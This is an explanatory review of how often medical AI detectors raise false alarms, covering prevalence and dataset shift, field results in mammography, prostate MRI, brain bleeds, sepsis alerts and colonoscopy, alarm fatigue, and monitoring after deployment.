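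The evidence that clear-cut controls inflate specificity is less consistent. *A Systematic Review of High Quality Diagnostic Tests for Chagas Disease*, a review of blood tests for this parasitic infection, found a specificity of 99% in studies of blood-bank samples and 96% in field studies. This would make the false-positive rate four times as high in the field, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Clinical accuracy of instrument-based SARS-CoV-2 antigen diagnostic tests*, a review of COVID tests, excluding case-control studies left specificity almost unchanged, at 98.5%. This may be because few other conditions produce the viral protein that these tests detect.

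### Prevalence and specificity in large reviews

Across many kinds of test, specificity tends to be lower where disease is more common. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a review of 23 meta-analyses that found a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each additional point of prevalence. The smaller figure applies to tests with a specificity of around 95%. For such a test, moving from 20% to 1% prevalence would lower the false-positive rate from 5% to roughly 3.5%. With a sensitivity of 90%, the PPV at 1% prevalence would be 21%, compared with 15% if the false-positive rate stayed at 5%.

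A later analysis covered 6,909 accuracy studies from 552 meta-analyses and left out case-control studies. Within each meta-analysis, it compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence quarter, the odds that a healthy person would test negative were 53% lower, and the odds that an ill person would test positive were 47% higher. If specificity were 95% in the low-prevalence quarter, it would be about 90% in the high-prevalence one, so the false-positive rate would roughly double.

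*Why sensitivity and specificity were 'associated with' prevalence*, a published letter about the analysis, objects that the 6,909 studies cover different tests for unrelated conditions. The analysis largely avoids this problem by comparing studies within each meta-analysis, where the tests and conditions are similar. The letter's stronger objection is that places with little disease need a very high specificity. If researchers choose stricter cut-offs where disease is rare, specificity will be higher and sensitivity lower there, which is the pattern in the data. The analysis could not separate the effect of different cut-offs from that of different patients.

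Two groups of patients can also have similar prevalence but differ in ways that change a test's sensitivity. In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) studied patients with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. A DNA test found the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in 98% of the Portuguese patients and 93% of the Mozambicans. Examining tissue under a microscope detected 96% of the infections in Portugal but only 66% in Mozambique, probably because the Mozambicans had fewer bacteria in their stomachs. A hospital that took its sensitivity estimate from a published study with matching prevalence could therefore still get the wrong figure.

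### When the inputs cause the disease

Correcting scores for prevalence makes sense when the disease causes the detector's inputs. Machine-learning researchers call this anticausal prediction, because the detector infers a cause from its effects. In causal prediction, the inputs come before the outcome, as when a model estimates the risk of a future heart attack from age and cholesterol.

Castro and colleagues suggest distinguishing causal from anticausal prediction in imaging by asking whether editing the image could have changed the correct answer. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change the result of a biopsy, so predicting the biopsy result is anticausal. But it could change a dermatologist's judgement that the mole looks suspicious, so predicting that judgement is causal. Two detectors that use the same photographs can therefore need different corrections if one was trained on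 biopsy results and the other on dermatologists' judgements.

A prevalence shift disturbs calibration but not sensitivity or specificity. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves that the reverse holds when a model predicts an outcome from its causes and the patients' characteristics change. A perfectly calibrated model then stays calibrated, but its sensitivity and specificity generally change.

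Suppose a model divides people into a low-risk group, 5% of whom will develop heart disease, and a high-risk group, 40% of whom will. It flags everyone in the high-risk group. High-risk people make up 10% of patients at a general practice and 70% at a specialist clinic.

| | General practice | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Share who develop heart disease | 8.5% | 29.5% |
| Sensitivity | 47% | 95% |
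| False-positive rate | 7% | 60% |
| PPV | 40% | 40% |
| Correct risk for a high-risk person | 40% | 40% |
| Risk after a prevalence correction | 40% | 75% |

The false-positive rate rises from 7% to 60%, even though the model's risk estimates are correct in both populations. A clinic that applied the prevalence correction because of its higher disease rate would tell high-risk patients that their risk was 75% instead of the correct 40%.

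Van Amsterdam tested the theory on published models for heart and blood-vessel disease by comparing their original AUROCs with those from later studies. The variance of the change in AUROC was about eight times as large for models that predict future illness as for those that diagnose existing illness. That fits the theory, but the comparison included only 11 diagnostic models, and the data contained no usable calibration figures.

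Many real detectors use both causes and effects of a disease as inputs. Software that searches patient records for cancer might use smoking, which causes some cancers, and weight loss, which can result from them. Neither rule holds exactly for such a detector. Van Amsterdam suggests using only causes or only effects where possible, and acknowledges that spectrum effects can disturb even a purely anticausal detector.

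According to the theory, when a diagnostic detector is tested at a second hospital, a stable AUROC with a change in calibration is better evidence that it can cope with a new setting than no change in either. If neither changes, the hospitals may be too similar for the test to be informative.

### One threshold on three mammography devices

Equipment can change the false-positive rate even when the patients are similar. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial product, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The software scores each examination from 0 to 100. The researchers used Youden's index to choose thresholds, first for all the mammograms together and then for each device.

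| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Share with cancer | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| False-positive rate at a shared threshold of 23 | 23.1% | 22.4% | 4.6% |
| Sensitivity at the shared threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Threshold chosen for the device | 37 | 30 | 16 |
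| False-positive rate at the device's threshold | 12.4% | 16.9% | 8.0% |
| Sensitivity at the device's threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| False-positive rate of the radiologists | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.1% |

At the shared threshold, the false-positive rate was five times as high on the Siemens device as on the Philips one, although cancer was equally common in both groups of women. Women with and without cancer both scored lower on the Philips device. The gap remained at about 10 points on average after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density, family history and previous surgery.

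These false-positive rates are for the software alone, without a radiologist to overrule it. They are high partly because Youden's index does not account for how rare cancer is.

Separate thresholds reduced the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and slightly raised overall sensitivity. They helped less on the Philips device, where finding four more cancers nearly doubled the number of false alarms. The radiologists' specificity was similar on all three devices, although their sensitivity ranged from 84% on the Siemens device to 95% on the GE one. An executive at iCAD, which makes the software, told Blum and colleagues that it was trained mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic devices. The researchers suspect that this explains the poor results on Philips mammograms, but they could not test it.

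The exact figures are uncertain because only 35 women examined on the Philips device had cancer. The researchers also chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, which probably makes the device-specific results look slightly too good.

Correcting for prevalence would have made the problem worse. Suppose a programme measured the software's error rates on the Philips device, then switched to Siemens and saw the share of flagged mammograms rise from 5.0% to 23.5%. Using the Rogan–Gladen formula with those error rates, the programme would attribute the rise to more disease and estimate that 31% of the women had cancer.

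### How to tell the changes apart

Castro and colleagues give separate names to the ways data can change between a detector's development and its use. These distinctions matter because each change needs a different response.

| Change | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | Pneumonia becomes more common during an outbreak | Correct the scores for the new prevalence |
| Manifestation shift | Screening finds smaller tumours than a clinic does | No general correction; test on local patients |
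| Acquisition shift | A hospital buys a new scanner | Standardise the images or set a new threshold |
| Population shift, in causal prediction | A heart-risk model meets older patients | Often none for a well-calibrated model |
| Annotation shift | Two hospitals use different criteria for "abnormal" | Relabel some of the cases |

Manifestation shift is the closest match to the spectrum effect. Castro and colleagues advise developers to begin by checking who was eligible for each dataset, which scanners the hospitals used and how they decided who was ill. These checks require no new patients and can rule out a pure prevalence shift before anyone calculates a correction.

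The most direct check compares the scores of people from both places whose diagnosis is known. If only prevalence has changed, healthy people's scores will have the same distribution in both places, and so will ill people's. An evaluator needs about 430 healthy people from each place for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 10%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 8,100 from each. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes about 200 ill people from each place, and finding 200 at 1% prevalence means screening about 20,000.

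If the false-positive rate differs between populations, the evaluator can compare subgroups to look for the reason. Elie and Coste used logistic regression to find which characteristics changed the smear test's accuracy after adjusting for the others. Smoking and education were associated with accuracy only because they were related to age, the clinical setting or infection with human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. The smear's false-positive rate was 24% in women with HPV and 7% in women without it. If the rates within such groups are the same across populations, an evaluator can reweight them to match the new population.

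Following up only the people the detector flags costs less than following up everyone, and it is often enough to show whether a rise in flags comes from more disease or from a higher false-positive rate. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 5.85% of people at 1% prevalence. If that share rises to 8% because disease is more common, prevalence is now about 3.5%, and about 40 of every 100 flagged people will be ill. If it rises to 8% because the false-positive rate is higher, only about 11 of every 100 will be ill.

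Evaluators can also look for changes before any diagnoses are available. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, compare new images with a reference set from the detector's original validation data. Their method has four steps:

1. Compare the detector's scores on the two sets. Also compare the images themselves, using features from a second neural network that learned without any diagnoses. Stop if neither comparison shows a difference.
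2. Estimate the new prevalence from the scores, and resample the reference set to match it.
3. Compare the image features again. If the difference has gone, the method attributes it to prevalence.
4. If a difference remains, the images have changed. Compare the scores again to find out whether prevalence has changed as well.

Comparing both scores and images is important because each can miss changes that the other reveals. With 250 mammography examinations, comparing scores alone detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while most of the image comparisons detected at least 80%. Scores were much better at detecting a change in prevalence.

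The method was tested on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, using reference sets of up to 2,000 images, or 1,000 examinations for mammography. It correctly identified a prevalence shift 85% of the time on average with 500 new images, and 95% of the time with 1,000. When prevalence and the images both changed, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images.

Those results may not carry over to rare diseases. The mammography task was to classify breast density, not to find a rare cancer. At 1% prevalence, about 10 of 1,000 images show the disease, and doubling the prevalence adds only 10 more. The method also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new kind of patient. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding records of patients' characteristics to separate the two.

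In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) survey methods that use causal reasoning to adapt detectors to new hospitals. They conclude that it remains unclear when these methods can reliably find what stays constant if scanning, labelling and the mix of disease all change at once. A hospital facing all three changes needs a sample of its own patients with confirmed diagnoses, including some whom the detector did not flag.

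## How many false positives do detectors produce in practice?

In field studies, the number of false alarms per true case ranges from about 0.2, for software that detects brain bleeds on emergency scans, to about 35, for software that detects lung cancer on X-rays from a population where it is rare. Prevalence explains much of this range. The number also depends on the threshold, what researchers count as one false alarm, and whether a doctor checks the alarm before it affects the patient.

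### Mammography trials in which AI supported radiologists

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening supported by a commercial program called Transpara. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the supported procedure. Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, with cut-offs meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also mark suspicious areas, and radiologists turned on these marks after looking at the images themselves. They were told to call back women in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

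The radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, but the number of false positives was almost the same (772 and 765). There were 44% fewer readings with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), reports the trial's final results, with a specificity of 98.5% in both groups and a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it.

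Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer cancers came to light between screening rounds (1.55 per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 1.76 without), a difference that could be due to chance. Random assignment should have given both groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the extra cancers found with AI would probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding some of them early was valuable, but others might never have harmed the woman.

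MASAI's workflow helps explain why false positives did not rise. A high score sent the examination to a second radiologist but did not by itself cause a woman to be called back. In the AI group, 3,800 examinations (7.2%) received the highest score, 10, and about 420 women had a cancer found at screening or in the following two years. Even if all of those women had scored 10, about 3,380 women without cancer would have too, more than four times as many as the radiologists called back unnecessarily. Using one reader for most examinations may also have helped, because a second reader can raise additional false alarms.

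*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women. The software labelled clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal. Its "safety net" showed an alert only if a radiologist had judged an examination normal and the software had classified it as highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The call-back rate was 3.7% with AI and 3.8% without it.

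These figures depend on a statistical adjustment, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. The adjustment accounts for which radiologists read the images and for the software's rating of how suspicious the images were. Before adjustment, the AI group had a higher call-back rate (4.4% compared with 3.8%) and a slightly lower PPV (14.5% compared with 15.6%). The adjusted result was similar in several further checks, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

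Denmark's results look even better. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women when the national programme added AI, while the false-positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. False positives per detected cancer therefore fell from 3.4 to 2.0. These figures compare two periods, so other changes could have contributed.

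The same software can raise the call-back rate or leave it unchanged, depending on the threshold. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of past mammograms, simulated replacing one of two readers with AI. At a threshold that matched the first reader's average sensitivity, call-backs rose from 2.7% to 3.3% and overall sensitivity rose from 73.9% to 76.2%. At a threshold that matched the first reader's specificity, the call-back rate stayed at 2.7% and sensitivity hardly changed. Disagreements that needed arbitration rose from 2.9% of examinations to 5.1% at the first threshold and 4.0% at the second.

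### False alarms from software alone

Detectors generally produce more false alarms when nobody checks their output. In the same simulation, AI working alone had a false-positive rate of 3.5%, compared with 2.2% for the first reader at the same sensitivity.

*Diagnostic Performance of an AI System for Mammography Risk Assessment* (Kvak, Kvaková and Biroš, 2026) tested another program on 309 screening mammograms from a Czech hospital. Senior radiologists considered 8 of them (2.6%) suspicious. The software flagged 7 of these and 43 others, for a PPV of 14%. With so few cases, the true PPV could be from about 7% to 26%. The radiologists' opinion was the reference standard, so a "true" alarm did not necessarily mean cancer. The study also excluded 29 examinations, probably among the hardest, on which the radiologists could not agree.

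Software for prostate MRI had a much higher false-positive rate. In *Evaluation of AI for prostate cancer detection in biparametric-MRI screening population data*, Langkilde, Gren and colleagues (2025) trained a network on scans from a Swedish screening trial and tested it on 268 others, 29 of which showed clinically significant cancer. The men had scans because of their PSA level, so cancer was much more common than in the general population. At a threshold that found 27 of the 29 cancers, the software wrongly flagged 114 scans, or 48% of those without cancer. Radiologists had a false-positive rate of 24% at the same sensitivity.

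Training on screening data was therefore not enough for the network, a standard research model, to match the radiologists. A commercial program had a similar problem in *A pilot study of AI-assisted reading of prostate MRI*, where it flagged 51% of 57 men, while local radiologists flagged 23% and an expert panel 14%.

Cancer was much rarer in a South Korean study described in the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*. Only 10 of its 10,285 chest X-rays showed cancer. The software found 9 of the cancers, with a false-positive rate of 3.1%, or about 319 false alarms. The radiologists found 6, with a rate of 0.3%, or about 31 false alarms.

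Bleeding in the brain is much more common among people who have an emergency head scan. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* tested a program from Viz.ai on 4,203 consecutive CT scans at a Florida hospital and found a sensitivity of 85%, a specificity of 98% and a PPV of 81%. These figures imply a prevalence of about 9%. A larger study by Savage and colleagues, summarised in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, found a PPV of 79% for a program from Aidoc. Its specificity was only 94%, but about 20% of the scans showed bleeding.

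Other emergency departments may see lower PPVs. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, estimates a PPV of 50% to 61% for unselected emergency patients. Prevalence can also vary within one hospital. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, 9.6% of patients with minor trauma had bleeding, compared with 38.4% of those with major trauma. False positive rates can also differ between products. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, the most sensitive of three programs had significantly lower specificity than the other two.

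### Hospital alerts for sepsis

Epic, a company that makes software for patient records, released a model in 2018 to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, but in 2021 *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found an AUROC of only 0.63 in 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. A later study, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, cites a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12% from earlier research on admitted patients. At a prevalence of 7%, this means about 170 false alarms per 1,000 stays.

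Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 stays in four US health systems. At thresholds that gave each version a sensitivity of 60%, the PPV was between 13% and 26% for the new version and between 7% and 14% for the old one.

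The new version had a lower PPV at the University of Michigan than at MetroHealth in Cleveland (13% compared with 20%), even though sepsis was more common at Michigan (4.1% of stays compared with 1.8%, after exclusions). Prevalence alone would have given Michigan the higher PPV, but its false-positive rate was about four times as high (17% compared with 4%). Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict in complex patients and in those who develop it after admission.

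A similar pattern appears across age groups in one hospital network. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version at three Boston-area hospitals. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% compared with 0.7%), but the PPV was lower in the older group (14% compared with 23%). The false-positive rate was 32% in the older patients and 0.8% in the younger ones.

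### Frames, alerts and patients

Sepsis alerts also show how the unit of counting changes the result. Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alarms. Tuttle and colleagues analysed the same patients in two ways:

- By hospital stay, they used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began. For patients without sepsis, they used the highest score from the whole stay. There were about 6 false alarms for every true one, and the AUROC was 0.86.
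- By prediction, they took the highest score from the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They repeated this every hour. There were about 24 false alarms for every true one, and the AUROC was 0.62.

Counting false positives by stay shows how many patients the software flags wrongly. Counting them by prediction is closer to what a nurse experiences, but the result depends on how soon sepsis must follow an alert for the alert to count as true. An alert ten hours before sepsis begins is false with a four-hour limit but true with a twelve-hour one. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, there were 24 to 69 alerts for each true one with a four-hour limit, 21 to 35 with a twelve-hour limit and 4 to 8 over the whole stay.

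In colonoscopy, detection software draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, studied 3,047 patients in Seoul who had a colonoscopy with system A, with system B or without AI. The two systems had false-positive rates of 3.2% and 0.6%, measured as shares of the frames in a test video rather than in these patients.

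| Unit | System A | System B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video frames with a false box | 3.2% | 0.6% | 5.3 |
| Separate false alarms per minute | 3.28 | 1.24 | 2.6 |
| Estimated false alarms per colonoscopy | 25 | 9 | 2.6 |
| Patients per 1,000 with an unnecessary removal | 193 | 146 | 1.3 |

The third row assumes that the test-video rates apply to the average inspection time of 7.6 minutes. A removal is unnecessary if the laboratory found nothing clinically significant in the tissue. The ratio is smaller per patient than per frame because doctors ignore most boxes and sometimes remove harmless tissue without a prompt from the software.

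Published false-positive counts for colonoscopy can differ more than a hundredfold because studies define a false positive differently. *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* (Hsieh, Tang and colleagues, 2021) found that clinical trials reported 0.07 to 0.2 false positives per colonoscopy, while detailed video analyses counted 26 to 27, even though one analysis used recordings from one of the trials. Some trials counted only boxes that followed an object continuously, but more than 90% of false boxes last less than half a second.

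In other kinds of imaging, researchers sometimes count false marks, and one scan can have several. *Autonomous Detection and Classification of PI-RADS Lesions in an MRI Screening Population* reports 0.875 false positives per patient for prostate MRI. The share of men with a false alarm could be lower than 87.5%, because some may have had two or three marks and others none.

The PPV depends on what counts as a true case. Kvak and colleagues also tested how well their software found any visible lesion, including benign ones. At a lower threshold, it flagged 82 of the 309 mammograms, and 68 of these had a lesion, so the PPV was 83%, compared with 14% for suspected cancer. The PPV was higher despite the larger number of alarms because 76 mammograms had a lesion of some kind and only 8 looked suspicious for cancer.

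### The results in one table

The table counts each person, examination or hospital stay once. Some figures are calculated from the published results.

| Detector and study design | Prevalence | False-positive rate | PPV | False alarms per 1,000 | False alarms per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mammography** | | | | | |
| MASAI, radiologists with AI (randomised trial) | 0.8% | 1.5% | 30.5% | 15 | 2.3 |
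| MASAI, radiologists alone | 0.7% | 1.5% | 25.5% | 14 | 2.9 |
| PRAIM, radiologists with AI (observational, adjusted) | 0.7% | 3.1% | 18% | 31 | 4.6 |
| PRAIM, radiologists alone | 0.6% | 3.3% | 15% | 33 | 5.7 |
| Czech study, AI alone (past examinations) | 2.6% | 14% | 14% | 139 | 6.1 |
| **Prostate MRI** | | | | | |
| Swedish study, AI alone (past examinations) | 11% | 48% | 19% | 425 | 4.2 |
| Swedish study, radiologists | 11% | 24% | 32% | 210 | 2.1 |
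| **Chest X-ray** | | | | | |
| South Korean study, AI alone (past examinations) | 0.1% | 3.1% | 3% | 31 | 35 |
| South Korean study, radiologists | 0.1% | 0.3% | 16% | 3 | 5 |
| **Bleeding in the brain** | | | | | |
| Viz.ai alone (past examinations) | 9% | 2% | 81% | 18 | 0.2 |
| Aidoc alone (prospective) | 20% | 6% | 79% | 46 | 0.3 |
| **Sepsis** | | | | | |
| Epic, first version (past stays) | 7% | 18% | 12% | 170 | 7 |
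| Epic, second version, Michigan (prospective) | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 160 | 7 |
| Epic, second version, MetroHealth (prospective) | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 40 | 4 |
| **Colonoscopy, unnecessary removals** | | | | | |
| Doctors with system A (prospective, not randomised) | 47% | 36% | 71% | 193 | 0.4 |
| Doctors with system B | 54% | 31% | 79% | 146 | 0.3 |
| Doctors alone | 48% | 29% | 76% | 150 | 0.3 |

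For PRAIM and colonoscopy, prevalence includes only cases that the doctors found.

The prostate software has a false-positive rate about 15 times as high as the chest X-ray software, but it raises far fewer false alarms per cancer found because cancer was about 100 times as common among the men scanned as among the people X-rayed. False alarms also differ in the harm they cause. One on a head scan may take up a few minutes of a radiologist's time, while one on a mammogram means more tests and often a worrying wait.

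### Ten rounds of screening

A woman who attends breast screening every two years from the age of 50 to 69 has about ten mammograms. If each had a false-positive rate of 3% and the results were independent, her chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%.

But the rounds are not independent. Some women have a harmless feature that looks suspicious every time, so the same women may get several false positives. The table shows how many of 1,000 women without cancer would have at least one false positive at a rate of 3% per round, depending on how the false positives are distributed among them.

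| Who gets the false positives | Total over ten rounds | Women with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The same 30 women every round | 300 | 30 |
| 100 women have a 21% risk per round, the others 1% | 300 | 177 |
| All women have an independent 3% risk | 300 | 263 |
| No woman has more than one | 300 | 300 |

The total number of false positives is easy to predict because it doesn't depend on who gets them. The number of women affected could be from 30 to 300, depending on how often the same women get false positives. Software might repeat its mistakes more consistently than people do, because the same program will probably give similar scores to similar images. But a biopsy that shows a feature is harmless may prevent another call-back for it.

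The false-positive rate also changes between rounds. In PRAIM's AI group, it was about 8.6% for women attending for the first time and 2.0% for women who had attended before, partly because radiologists can compare later mammograms with earlier ones. If rounds were independent, a woman screened once at 8.6% and nine times at 2.0% would have a 24% chance of at least one false positive. Using the first-round rate for all ten rounds would give 59%.

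Women may stop attending screening after a false positive, which reduces the number of later false positives. Researchers would have to follow the same women through all ten rounds to find out how many have at least one.

### How doctors filter false alarms

A false alarm from the software becomes a false positive for the patient only if a doctor acts on it. PRAIM recorded what happened to the alerts from its safety net:

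- Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them.
- A group of radiologists reviewed the accepted cases and called back 541 women.
- Of these women, 204 had cancer and 337 did not.

For every cancer, there were about ten false alerts but only 1.7 unnecessary call-backs. Another radiologist read each examination and might have found some of the 204 cancers without the alert. Dismissing false alerts still takes time. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations with a safety-net alert and 16 seconds for those the software had labelled normal.

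Radiologists had already rated 81 of the prostate software's 114 false-positive scans as unlikely to show significant cancer. Langkilde and colleagues describe some causes of these false alarms, such as a vein beside the prostate and a distortion caused by gas in the rectum.

Earlier images make harmless findings easier to dismiss. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan et al., 2026) examined Norwegian mammograms that two AI models had both placed in their top 5%. Almost 90% of mammograms with scores that high did not show cancer. Two radiologists reviewed 120 of these false alarms, about 70% of which were calcifications (small calcium deposits) with no other finding. They judged 93% of the mammograms completely normal when they had earlier images for comparison, and 58% when they did not. They knew that none of the women had cancer, which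 probably made the alarms easier to dismiss than in ordinary screening.

Doctors can also dismiss correct alarms, as arbitrators did for 93 women in the London study of Google's mammography software. Human review therefore reduces false positives but risks dismissing some of the cancers that the software finds.

### Missed cancers and alarm fatigue

People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when 1% did. In 2013, Karla Evans and colleagues found a similar effect in breast screening. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers researchers had added to their normal work, but 12% when they read the same images in a session where half of the cases had cancer.

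The effect works partly like a higher threshold, so readers also raise fewer false alarms when cancer is rare. A study of doctors reading an enriched test set may therefore overestimate both their sensitivity and their false-positive rate in screening. AI could reduce the effect by grouping high-risk examinations together, since cancer is much more common among them. Such grouping may have helped in MASAI, but the trial did not test whether it did.

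Frequent false alarms can cause alarm fatigue, in which people pay less attention to all alarms. Chung and colleagues suspect that this happened with system A. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 50.4% of patients with system B, 43.4% with system A and 44.3% without AI. Both systems detected every polyp on the test video, so the lower rate with system A was probably not due to the software missing polyps. These results are consistent with alarm fatigue but don't prove it, because the study did not assign patients at random and the two systems had different training data.

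*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a Canadian study of 1,700 colonoscopies, provides more direct evidence. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three patients of the day but only 39.9% of later ones, while the rate without AI stayed at about 40% all day. The benefit of AI disappeared after the first three patients, but doctors did no worse than without it. In the randomised trial *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, AI made almost no difference to adenoma detection (38.4% with it and 37.7% without).

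Detectors do not always produce this many false alarms. *Advanced computer-aided detection system exhibits no more false positives than experienced endoscopists* states the result of a recent comparison on images of colon polyps. Chung and colleagues suggest, from their own experience, that more doctors might accept fewer than ten false alarms per colonoscopy.

Hospitals often mute an alert for several hours after it goes off to limit alert fatigue. This reduces interruptions, but an early false alarm can suppress a later, correct alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting sepsis alerts for eight hours, the AUROC by prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

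### Following wrong advice

Some doctors trust the software too much, a tendency called automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%.

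In colonoscopy, a false alarm can lead doctors to remove harmless tissue. Among patients who had tissue removed, nothing clinically significant was found in 29% of those examined with system A, 21% with system B and 24% without AI. Hsieh and colleagues also found that doctors removed significantly more non-cancerous polyps with AI in four of six randomised trials, typically about twice as many. Some of these removals were justified, because certain polyps in this category can develop into cancer.

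Wrong reassurance may be harder to notice than a false alarm. In PRAIM, among examinations the software labelled normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 (1.3 per 10,000) in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 (2.3 per 10,000) in the control group, where they did not see the label. Some radiologists may have looked less carefully at images when they could see the normal label, but the difference is only just larger than chance would usually produce, and the groups were not randomised.

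## How are false positives monitored after deployment?

Monitoring usually starts with a count of the detector's alarms, because hospitals can count them from the first day of use, while it may take years to find out which patients the detector missed. When Google tried its mammography software on new patients in London, a count of alarms showed within two weeks that the thresholds were far too low.

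### Google's software on old and new mammograms

Kelly and colleagues first ran the software on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services, most of them screened in 2015 or 2016. Within 39 months, 2,001 of the women were diagnosed with cancer. The original screening found 876 of these cancers, the next screening found 789, and the other 336 were diagnosed between the two. The table compares the software, working alone, with the first person who read each mammogram.

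| | Software | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Share of women flagged | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| False alarms per 1,000 women | 56 | 47 |
| False alarms per cancer flagged | 6.0 | 6.3 |

The software raised more false alarms than the first reader but slightly fewer per cancer detected. Its specificity counted as "noninferior" because the study allowed it to be up to five percentage points lower than the first reader's. That margin is generous when nearly everyone is healthy, since a specificity of 90.2% would have been at the limit but produced twice as many false alarms as the first reader.

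The team then ran the software at two of the five services, both in London, on new mammograms from 9,266 women between November 2023 and February 2024. The software did not affect anyone's care. Google had set the first thresholds using images from around 2016, and the team raised them after reviewing about two weeks of results.

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First threshold** | | |
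| Women | 1,358 | 2,320 |
| Flagged by the software | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| Flagged by the first reader | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| **Raised threshold** | | |
| Women | 1,862 | 3,726 |
| Flagged by the software | 6.7% | 10% |
| Flagged by the first reader | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The software was meant to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. Service 1 just met this target, but at service 2 the gap was still 5.3 points. Among 3,726 women, chance alone would move a 10% rate by only about one point. Kelly and colleagues also saw large swings from week to week, so two weeks of data may have been a poor guide to the following month.

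The AUROC for individual breasts was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, counting only cancers found at screening. It could not reveal the problem because it does not depend on the threshold. In the two-bell-curve model, if a new machine raised everyone's measurement by 0.36 standard deviations, a threshold that used to give a false-positive rate of 5.9% would give 11.5%, but the AUROC would not change.

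### Why more cancer cannot explain the rise

At the first thresholds, the software flagged about 439 of 3,678 women. Doctors found 73 cancers in the whole London study, including the weeks after the thresholds changed. Even if the first thresholds had flagged all 73, more than 80% of the flagged women would have had no cancer found at screening. A few may have had cancers that the readers missed, but in the older data the software flagged only about 2.4 such cancers per 1,000 women.

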